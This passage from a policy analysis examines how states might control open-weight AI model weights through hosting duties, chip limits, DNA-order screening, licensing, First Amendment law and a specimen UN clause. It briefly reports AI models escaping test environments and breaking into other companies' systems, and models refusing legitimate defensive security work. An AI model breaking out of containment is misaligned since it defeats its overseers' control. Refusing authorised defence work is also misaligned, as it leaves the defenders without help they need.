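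A duty on hosts could require sites to remove listed models, search for obvious derivatives and keep records of large downloads. It could also require cloud providers to refuse to offer the models and to verify customers who rent enough chips to run them. Kimi K3's licence already requires large businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so a regulator could start with Moonshot's list of those businesses. The licence's requirement does not apply to companies that use the model only internally.

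Such duties would face opposition. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter against additional restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories said these models support competition and customers' control over their own systems. Microsoft, as a cloud provider, would have to carry out some of these duties.

National law also doesn't reach hosts in other countries. MacCarthy regards these offshore hosts as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China, but only on narrow technical risks such as biological weapons. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so without China's cooperation a takedown would usually leave the original source online.

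### Chips

A large model is useless without enough memory to hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a user compresses each to half a byte, the model takes up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips, which in practice means three servers with eight chips each. Beam, with about 501 billion parameters, would fit on four chips. GPT-OSS-120B fits on one, and Muse Glimmer needs no data centre at all.

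The 24 chips for Kimi K3 provide only about 3 per cent of the computing power at which the US rule of November 2026 starts to apply. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Chip controls are even less suited to stopping a terrorist group, because it needs a few servers for a few weeks and can rent them.

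Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack, in which the model processed 100 million fragments of text, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. A cloud provider that checked only its biggest customers would miss someone spending so little. Checking everyone who rents a single server would burden many thousands of legitimate customers, and the provider still might not know which model they were running.

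Gomes proposes building the controls into chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, run the most capable models only in registered installations, and periodically report to a licensing authority. A chip that failed to report would lose some of its abilities. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips will remain in use for years without these features, and that the plan depends on a few companies, mainly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. He compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol.

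Such chips could eventually make it harder to run the largest published models in secret. They would do little about smaller models unless the rules also covered personal computers, which few governments would attempt. This is a serious limitation because even the weakest of Reflection's 13 models beat the human reference on the pathogen test.

### Penalties and physical materials

Paragraph 2 of the resolution already covers attempts to make these weapons, so the open question is whether to punish earlier steps, such as distributing a version of a model with its refusals removed. Britain makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. An equally broad offence for models could catch thousands of researchers and hobbyists, so it would be better to require proof that the person intended to cause harm or knowingly helped someone who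 did. This narrower offence would still let the police act before an attack.

Civil liability can influence companies, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Gomes suggests making businesses that deploy modified models liable for defects under the EU's revised product liability law, and concedes that liability does not deal with non-commercial misuse.

Controls on physical materials are the most promising intervention. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still has to obtain the pathogen, precursor chemical or enriched uranium. These controls work whichever model the attacker used, and they don't require a new interpretation of Resolution 1540, because the supplier groups' lists already cover many such items.

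Someone without access to a dangerous virus might try to order its genetic material from a company that makes DNA. The company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. Many large suppliers do this, but a customer they refuse can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would remove that option, at least in countries that enforced it. States would also need rules for laboratory machines that let buyers make DNA themselves.

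AI could weaken the screening as well. The test suite behind Reflection's DNA design task also measures whether an AI agent can get a sequence past these checks. Suppliers should therefore test their screening against customers who have AI help, and examine both the customer and the sequence.

Precursor chemicals are harder to screen because many have large civilian markets. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used front companies to buy chemicals for the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Suppliers can report new customers, odd quantities and cash payments, but a company that sells only one ingredient may notice nothing unusual, so the reports need to reach a single authority that can connect the purchases.

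## Could states require permission before weights are published?

States could require permission before a developer publishes weights. For a weapons-capable model, this is the last point at which a refusal achieves much, because nobody can recall a published file. China already makes developers register new releases, though it seems to allow them all. Several American bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but US courts might treat blocking the publication of weights as censorship.

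### Forms of the duty

The lightest duty would be to test a model and report the results before publishing it. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily before it released GPT-OSS-120B in 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as good at biology as they could make it, and concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" grade.

A government could instead impose a waiting period, during which the developer offers only hosted access. If outsiders find a dangerous use in that time, the developer can still withdraw the model. The wait would put open developers much further behind, since their models already trail the best closed ones by four to ten months and a six-month wait would make that ten to sixteen. Somebody would also need the power to extend the wait. Otherwise, the developer could publish as soon as it ended, regardless of what outsiders had found.

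Under staged access, vetted researchers get the model first, and the public gets it later or never. The Just Security article on open-source models suggests this for models that could help design biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also looks for an approach between full openness and full closure, with tiered release, technical safeguards and better preparation by society. Judging by the LLaMA leak, letting researchers work with the weights on guarded machines would probably be safer than sending them the files.

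A licence goes further, because the developer cannot publish until a regulator agrees. The strictest option is a ban on publishing any model above a set level of capability, whatever its benefits. A ban gives officials less discretion and developers more certainty than a licence does, but which models it covers depends on how capability is measured. It would also need a way to end, for example once equally capable models are public elsewhere.

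### What governments have proposed

According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, governments in Europe, China and elsewhere are promoting open models while doing little to address the risks. The European Union's AI Act does not require permission to publish weights, but developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce the risks even if the weights are open.

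The Trump administration reviews new models under an officially voluntary arrangement. MacCarthy reports that the arrangement apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the newer model skip tests just because its weights will be public.

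In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic sent lawmakers its own draft in October. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) says it would let the government block a launch if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not included. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to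 stop.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer American bills, which appear here alongside China's draft and the measures already in force.

| Measure | What happens before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Government review, apparently not for open-weight models | In operation |
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval, with checks by independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
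| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models inside the company, and the commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill, no Republican sponsor |
| China's registration duty | Developer registers the release with the commerce ministry | In force since 16 October |
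| China's draft catalogue | Automatic licence for open-source release | Comments closed on 15 November |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At their present pace, open-weight models would pass today's best closed models well before then. The present Congress also ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

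Publishing weights would seem to count as releasing a model under any of these bills, unless Congress adds an exemption like the administration's. Congress is under pressure to add one. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, counts more than 250 organisations besides Nvidia and Microsoft that signed the summer's letter defending open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid ceding the field to China. Requiring a licence for the few most dangerous models would be compatible with both the legislation and Hedlin's proposal.

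Slater also observes that AI bills often assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can control what happens downstream, which is not how open-source development works. In California, developers persuaded legislators to correct several such mismatches. A duty that applies before release has less of this problem, because the developer still has sole control at that point. It would be harder to apply to the thousands of people who publish modified versions of somebody else's model.

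Beijing has the power to stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Open releases spread Chinese technology around the world and help start-ups attract money and staff. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve all their users. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for open source and, in his next point, for "security and controllability". Under the October draft, the ministry could keep approving every application, or it could start refusing some and so turn the automatic licence into a real one.

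### Would a US licence be censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge did temporarily bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after others published similar information.

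If posting weights is speech, requiring a licence to post them is a prior restraint. The closest precedents are about encryption.

#### Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules then covered encryption, so he needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A computer translates it into object code, the ones and zeros it runs.

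*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts what followed. A district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and suggested that object code was too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but more cautiously. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code's ability to run on a machine did not remove its protection. It expressly declined to rule on object code. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

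In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, which the government had just relaxed. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it, treating the order as aimed mainly at what the program did.

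Courts have protected source code when people use it to communicate, and *Corley* shows that courts can uphold a restriction even then. Gomes overstates this protection in writing that courts have "consistently held" code to be protected expression, and that a ban on publishing it must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.

#### Files for printed guns

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making guns on a 3D printer. The company sued, and in 2016 an appeals court, citing national security, declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented and cited *Corley*.

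After a settlement and a further round of lawsuits by several states, the Commerce Department took over these controls in 2020. Its rules normally exempt anything published, but not files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. This is a useful precedent for weights because it shows that US export law can keep control of a file that would otherwise count as published. The analogy is limited because a printer turns the file into a gun part by itself, whereas a person who asks a model about a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work.

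#### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights generally aren't speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights are billions of numbers used mainly to control what a machine does, and even a skilled engineer cannot read them. Being able to learn something from weights doesn't make them speech. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over, and nobody thinks this makes padlocks speech. Weights might count as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of the training text, but people seldom publish them for use as data.

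Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. A restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, much as a ban on a video game would, though most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. Somebody might also post weights to protest regulation. The government could still win that case if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if it restricted speech no more than necessary.

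The case for protection is stronger when it starts from what models produce, because a language model makes text, whereas a gun file makes an object. A regulator that blocks a model because it explains virology too well is arguably objecting to the information itself. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends chatbot outputs along these lines and says the law protects speech "precisely because it is powerful". Rozenshtein's point about legibility may also weaken as researchers get better at identifying what individual parts of a model do.

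Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers both theories, that weights are like code and that outputs are speech, as objections to a Californian safety bill, SB 1047. Its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the constitutional case against it was "quite weak". A narrow licensing requirement for weapons-capable models would probably survive a court challenge, but no court seems to have ruled on weights directly.

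#### Building in protections anyway

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any regime that licenses them should have First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because leaving out protections that turn out to be required would do much more harm than including unnecessary ones. If courts decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a regime without protections while a dangerous model is awaiting a decision, and the developer could then publish it. Unnecessary protections would only add some delay and paperwork.

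The safeguards might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and get a prompt ruling. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules for lacking such limits. A licensing rule for weights could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, require written reasons for any refusal, and limit the criteria to what the model adds to someone's ability to make a weapon.

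A large trial with novices could take longer than a 60-day deadline allows. If the developer may publish once the deadline passes, a regulator that finishes late cannot undo the release. Testers could start on an early version while training continues, and a judge could grant an extension if the first results look bad. A prompt hearing would also make it harder for officials to use the licence against a company they dislike. Some observers suspected this motive after the June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

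### The loss of outside research

Outside researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, test how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a developer's experiments. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that only a closed model's own developer can examine how it works inside. It also gives a security example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but those models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking.

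Supporters of a licence can reply that vetted researchers could still have access to the weights, and that providers can relax safeguards for trusted defenders, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. This only partly answers the objection, because vetting favours well-known institutions and a company under attack cannot wait weeks for approval. Developers that choose their own critics may choose lenient ones, so an independent body should do the vetting. Much of the research can continue on models below any sensible threshold for a licence, though some dangers may appear only in the strongest models.

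### Dependence on foreign suppliers

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats the possible end of open releases as a problem of sovereignty.

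A permission requirement could affect government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. An index of these projects, which one of its compilers describes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, covers 139 in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 large language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. More than half of these 40 rely at least partly on weights that somebody else published.

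Copies already downloaded would keep working, so a licence would affect these projects only if they wanted a newer model that was above the threshold. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* adds that a European country which adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically swaps one dependency for another. Chatham House agrees that open models can leave a middle power dependent, but considers them significantly better than foreign proprietary ones.

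The objection will get stronger if the most useful models are all weapons-capable, because smaller countries would then depend on hosted access, which a foreign government can cut off overnight. A licensing state could reduce that dependence by letting other governments hold a restricted model's weights in secure data centres, on the same security terms as its own companies. The diffusion rule's treatment of Poland gives smaller countries a reason to want a written commitment to this.

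### Concentration of power

Three providers account for about 88 per cent of the AI that American businesses use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the open-weight developer Reflection. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that open models are the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments. An activist can run such a model without a company recording the conversation or closing the account.

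Closed developers would gain from a licence that held back their open competitors, which is a reason to be wary when they recommend one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company has never advocated a ban, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) responds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

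The reply is that an activist rarely needs a model that can coach someone through growing a virus. If states required permission only for models that can help with weapons, developers could still freely publish less dangerous ones, preserving price competition and users' privacy. But general ability and weapons ability tend to rise together, so a threshold set today could cover most good models in a few years. Open developers would then need a way to publish strong models that are weak in the dangerous subjects.

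### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising way to do that is to filter the training data. An attacker can quickly undo training that teaches a model to refuse, but would have to teach the model any knowledge that was filtered out.

In August 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without documents on dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million fragments of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas methods applied after training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

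The attack was not a large one, however. By the usual count it took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations,

which a single H100 chip at 40 per cent of full speed could do in under nine hours. A group with a few servers and a good collection of papers could go much further. The team also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

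Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, with weaker results. Its filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reduced a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would earn 25 per cent, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33,

or a third of what the model knew beyond chance.

In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried removing words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to neighbouring subjects, and it worked better as models grew. They estimated that their largest filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much training compute to become as good at medical text as an unfiltered one. That model had fewer than two billion weights,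 whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. It is hard to know whether the trend continues that far, because a very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology.

Results from filtering in released models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of GPT-OSS-120B, and the model still beat the human reference score on Reflection's test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left out the viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the sequences of 110 human viruses.

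Filtering therefore works better as a way to qualify for a licence than as a substitute for one. A developer could submit a filtered model, testers could try to train the removed knowledge back in on a realistic budget, and the regulator could approve publication if the testers failed. Virologists would lose a useful tool, but the developer could offer them a hosted version that includes the missing biology. It could make that version by training the filtered model further on the removed material instead of starting from scratch.

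## What would a binding clause on weights say, and would states carry it out?

If only one country required permission to publish weights, a developer elsewhere could still publish an equally capable model. The Security Council could bind every state at once with a short resolution patterned on Resolution 1540. Whether states would carry it out is much less certain, because many have been slow to meet the duties they already have. Either of the two countries with the leading developers could also veto the resolution.

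### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration. No government has proposed it.

> All states shall, in order to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors:
>
> 1. *Covered weights.* Treat the weights of any AI model as related materials if a national authority tests the model without its safeguards and finds that it can give real help in making or using such weapons. Test every model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and any other model that gives good reason for concern, and treat its weights as covered until the test is complete. Apply the finding to compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions. Accept a finding of danger by the state where the developer is based.
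> 2. *Register.* Require everyone who holds covered weights to register as a custodian, declare the storage sites, permanent copies and file fingerprints, and report a suspected theft within 24 hours.
> 3. *Protection.* Require custodians to protect covered weights against well-resourced terrorist groups, organised criminals and insiders, and inspect custodians to check that they do.
> 4. *Export and transfer.* Require a licence to send covered weights to another state or give them to another custodian. Hosted access needs no licence, but its providers must take effective measures against customers who seek such weapons.
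> 5. *Published weights.* Forbid the publication of covered weights without permission, and require hosting sites to remove copies published in breach of this rule. Parts 2 to 4 do not apply to weights that were public before the finding.

Part 1 keeps Resolution 1540's term "related materials" but drops the condition that a treaty, an arrangement or a control list must already cover the item. The UN Security Council is free to do this because it wrote the resolution's definitions "for the purpose of this resolution only". Part 1 relies on a test result instead of a list, and it replaces "could be used", a standard that a laptop would meet, with "real help". The national authority is the weak point, because a government that wants to spare its own developer can test badly and find nothing. Other states could test the model themselves only if they had a copy.

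The register is based on sub-paragraph 3(a), which requires states to account for related materials in production, use, storage and transport. Those four stages suit weights fairly well. Training is production, so late checkpoints would belong on the register, and running the model is use. Unlike a register of materials, this one lists custodians and authorised copies rather than a quantity, because someone can steal weights by copying them without reducing the quantity held.

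Part 3 combines the duty to secure materials, also in 3(a), with the duty of physical protection in 3(b). Both require only "appropriate effective" measures. The clause names the attackers, which makes it harder for a government to claim that a locked door meets that standard.

Part 4 departs further from Resolution 1540. Sub-paragraph 3(d) covers transit and trans-shipment as well as export. The clause leaves transit out, because an encrypted file sent from Oregon to Frankfurt crosses several countries whose officials can't tell whether it contains weights or a film. It adds transfers within a country, because the custodian most careless about theft may be a domestic one. Sub-paragraph 3(d) also covers services such as financing and transport. For weights, the nearest equivalent is renting out storage and servers, and a state could penalise a cloud company that knowingly stored unlicensed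 copies. The border controls in 3(c) would be of little use, though the police cooperation it also requires would still help.

Part 5 has no counterpart in paragraph 3, because plutonium cannot be published. Part 5 would also reverse the usual exemption for items in the public domain. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out, and that law would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

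A new resolution would probably also have to repeat paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, which protects the rights of parties to the three weapons treaties. They include access to technology for peaceful purposes. A country that failed to get a licence for a model its hospitals wanted could cite those rights.

### Three kinds of state

| | State with a frontier developer | State hosting foreign-owned data centres | State with neither |
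|---|---|---|---|
| Enact | Compulsory tests, licences, permission to publish, criminal penalties | A duty on operators to declare covered weights, powers of entry, licences for onward transfer | An offence of holding or passing on covered weights without authorisation, a power to seize copies |
| Inspect | Developers' storage sites, access logs and staff vetting | Buildings, guards and the machines that hold the weights | Hosting sites, if someone reports an unlawful copy |
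| Report | Numbers of covered models and custodians, thefts, licences refused | Number of sites, home states of the owners, thefts | A contact point and a statement that no custodian has registered |

#### A state with a frontier developer

The United States and China would have the most to do. Neither has a law that requires developers to register or guard weights held within the country.

Inspection itself need not be expensive. Suppose a country has five developers with covered models, each developer keeps permanent copies at ten sites, and three inspectors spend a week at every site twice a year. That takes

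5 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 300 person-weeks,

or about seven full-time inspectors who each work 44 weeks a year. Testing the models would cost far more, especially if it included large trials with novices. The inspectors would also have to be unusually well qualified, and AI companies would want to hire them.

These states should report only numbers to the 1540 Committee, because a list of sites shared among its fifteen governments would not stay confidential for long.

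#### A state hosting foreign-owned data centres

Suppose an American company keeps a covered model in a data centre in Indonesia. Under the clause, the company needs an American licence to send the weights there, and the Indonesian government has to register and inspect the site. The US government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near the machines, because some of the inspectors might be spies. Indonesia could reasonably refuse to take responsibility for a site that its officials cannot enter.

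The two governments could divide the work. Indonesian inspectors would check the doors, guards, local staff and the machines' serial numbers, and an auditor acceptable to both governments would check the software and logs. For each copy, the register would need to name both the company that runs the building and the company that holds the encryption keys, since they may not be the same. If the keys were in California, a burglar in Indonesia might get nothing usable, but a bribed employee in California could leak the weights.

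Some hosting states would have to start with basic legislation. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, have enacted export-control laws. The other five would have to create a licensing system before they could license the onward transfer of weights. Companies choose sites for cheap power and land, and a country that wants their investment may hesitate to regulate them strictly.

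#### A state with neither

A small state without developers or large data centres would still need a law, because otherwise a thief could store stolen weights there and give them away without committing an offence. The law could be only a page or two long. The state wouldn't have to test models, since it would accept other states' findings.

States can already get help drafting the laws that Resolution 1540 requires. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a pilot project in which lawyers and students drafted prototype legislation for free, mainly for the Caribbean. Paragraph 7 of the resolution also invites states to assist those that lack the legal expertise or money to carry it out.

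States would find it harder to report accurately on weights than on plutonium. A declaration that a state has no plutonium, which the matrix records as "NA", stays true until somebody ships some in. A declaration that it has no controlled weights could become false in the half-hour it takes to copy a file, and the government might never know. It would be more honest for the state to declare only that no custodian has registered.

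### How well have states carried out Resolution 1540?

States were supposed to send their first reports on Resolution 1540 within six months, by late October 2004. Some took far longer, but by August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported, according to the United Nations summary of that month's Security Council briefing. Only 48 states, or a quarter, had put forward national plans for carrying out the resolution.

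Reports and plans show only that states have done the paperwork. The matrices record laws, but even a complete count of their Xs would not show how much of the resolution works in practice. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council identified several areas that needed more attention, including enforcement, the financing of proliferation, export controls, and accounting for and securing related materials. A clause on weights would depend heavily on export controls and on accounting and security.

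One reason for the slow progress is a shortage of officials. The Stimson Center observes that countries with little capacity struggle to decide what to legislate first, because treaties, UN resolutions and export-control regimes impose overlapping requirements. It cites a survey that reached the national contact points of 105 states, 34 of which replied. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role, and the 71 who did not reply were probably no better informed.

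The Committee's Group of Experts can do little about this. Unlike the expert groups of other Council committees, it has no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and it cannot tell a state how best to carry out the resolution. All the duties officially rank equally, so the Committee has no common method for judging where the risk is greatest. These limits would be a serious handicap in controlling model weights, because nearly all the risk lies in the few countries that hold them. An expert would need to be able to call the government of a country with a new frontier developer and ask what it was doing.

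The Committee has also been slow to produce guidance. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a technical reference guide. In November 2025 its chair told the Council that it had approved one in September, about fourteen years after the request. The guide is voluntary and covers only export controls, the subject of one sub-paragraph of the resolution. If the compute needed for a given capability does fall about sixfold a year, a committee working at that pace could not keep a threshold up to date. A clause on weights would therefore have to leave the threshold to a technical body that can change it by majority vote.

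The Stimson Center considers the Resolution 1540 matrix instrumental in helping states understand their responsibilities, and says that the need to report makes ministries of trade, health and foreign affairs talk to one another. A clause on weights would depend less on the average state's performance than Resolution 1540 does, because dangerous pathogens and chemicals are in laboratories and factories almost everywhere, whereas a few governments would do most of the work of guarding weights. The loss would be modest if 150 states without weights passed a short law and then forgot about it, but a failure in the United States or China would defeat most of the clause's purpose.

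The next opportunity to change anything is the comprehensive review due by December 2027. What's In Blue reports that in December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct it. According to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*, the review comes almost five years before the Committee's mandate expires, so members could argue about new technology without risking the Committee's existence.

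Some preparation is under way outside the Committee. In September 2025, British universities and officials began an initiative with the UN disarmament office to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect the resolution, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. The review could reasonably add a voluntary question about weights to the matrix if Russia did not object, but a binding duty would require a decision by the Council.

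### May the Council legislate?

A new clause would revive the 2004 complaint that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for all other states. Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, published by SIPRI, recounts that the permanent members first negotiated among themselves, which caused some consternation. At an open meeting on 22 April 2004, most speakers supported the substance of the draft, but most also had reservations about the Council acting as a legislature. According to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), the text evolved from a counter-proliferation initiative into a narrower code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept.

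The legal objection is that the Council may act under Chapter VII only against a particular threat, because Article 39 of the UN Charter requires it to determine that a threat to peace exists. Ahlström replies that the restriction to particular threats comes from the Council's past practice, not from the article's wording. The list of measures short of force in Article 41 is also not exhaustive. Nothing in the Charter therefore puts Resolution 1540 plainly beyond the Council's powers, although Ahlström leaves open whether lawmaking by the Council is effective or legitimate.

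A second legal argument concerns weapons. The Charter lets the Council and the General Assembly make recommendations about general limits on armaments, and the International Court of Justice has said that states are bound only by the limits they have accepted. The argument seems weaker against a clause on weights, since a commercial language model is not an armament. But that also makes the political complaint stronger, because the Council would be regulating a civilian product that hundreds of millions of people use.

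The Council may first have to find, under Article 39, that AI threatens peace. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's approach. The specimen clause may avoid the need for a new finding because it deals with weights only as a means to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Council already decided in 2004 that the spread of those weapons is a threat. A broader resolution on AI and cyberattacks could not rely on that decision.

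Defenders of Resolution 1540 also argued that the threat was too urgent to wait for a treaty. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst record Spain's view that the resolution merely continued the work begun after 11 September 2001. Ahlström suggests judging a resolution of disputed legality by whether states carry it out. By that measure, the 185 first reports show that most governments came to accept Resolution 1540, whatever they thought of the procedure.

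The argument from urgency is stronger for weights than it was for the weapons covered in 2004, because models improve so quickly, but fairness is also a bigger problem. Most countries have pathogens and industrial chemicals to secure, but few have a frontier developer. Part 5 of the clause would ask countries without one to give up future downloads that some of them depend on, under rules drafted largely by the two countries that would keep the models. Norway told the Council in 2004 that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin". A comparable bargain for weights might guarantee other states hosted access, or a guarded copy, in return for restraint on publication. Without such a bargain, many governments would probably pass the required law and enforce it half-heartedly.

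### Would the permanent members agree?

The United States and China have the leading developers, and both can veto a Security Council resolution, as can Britain, France and Russia. So far the American and Chinese governments have used their controls mainly to keep technology from rival states or under national ownership. A resolution modelled on 1540 would be different, because each government would have to want the other to guard its own models well.

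The United States and China could plausibly both accept such a clause. A terrorist group that stole a weapons-capable model from a careless Chinese company could use it against Americans, and one stolen from an American company could be used against China. The clause also doesn't require either country to share anything, since it sets a minimum for protection and leaves states free to refuse licences to their rivals.

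The specimen clause sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because ECCN 4E091 and China's October draft both used that number, so diplomats would start from a figure that officials in both capitals have already put in writing. The match shows little more than that, because the United States has repealed its entry, China's draft is not final, and both governments used the number to decide what may leave the country. The threshold is probably too high, so Part 1 lets an authority test smaller models.

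Part 5 is the most likely to be cut or weakened, since neither government currently stops open releases. The permanent members could weaken the ban to a request, as the Council did with control lists in 2004. The remaining four parts would still protect closed models, but a developer could be obliged to guard its weights while remaining free to publish them.

#### The Council and AI in late 2026

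The Council discussed AI and related technology a good deal in the autumn of 2026 but did not come close to creating such a duty. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

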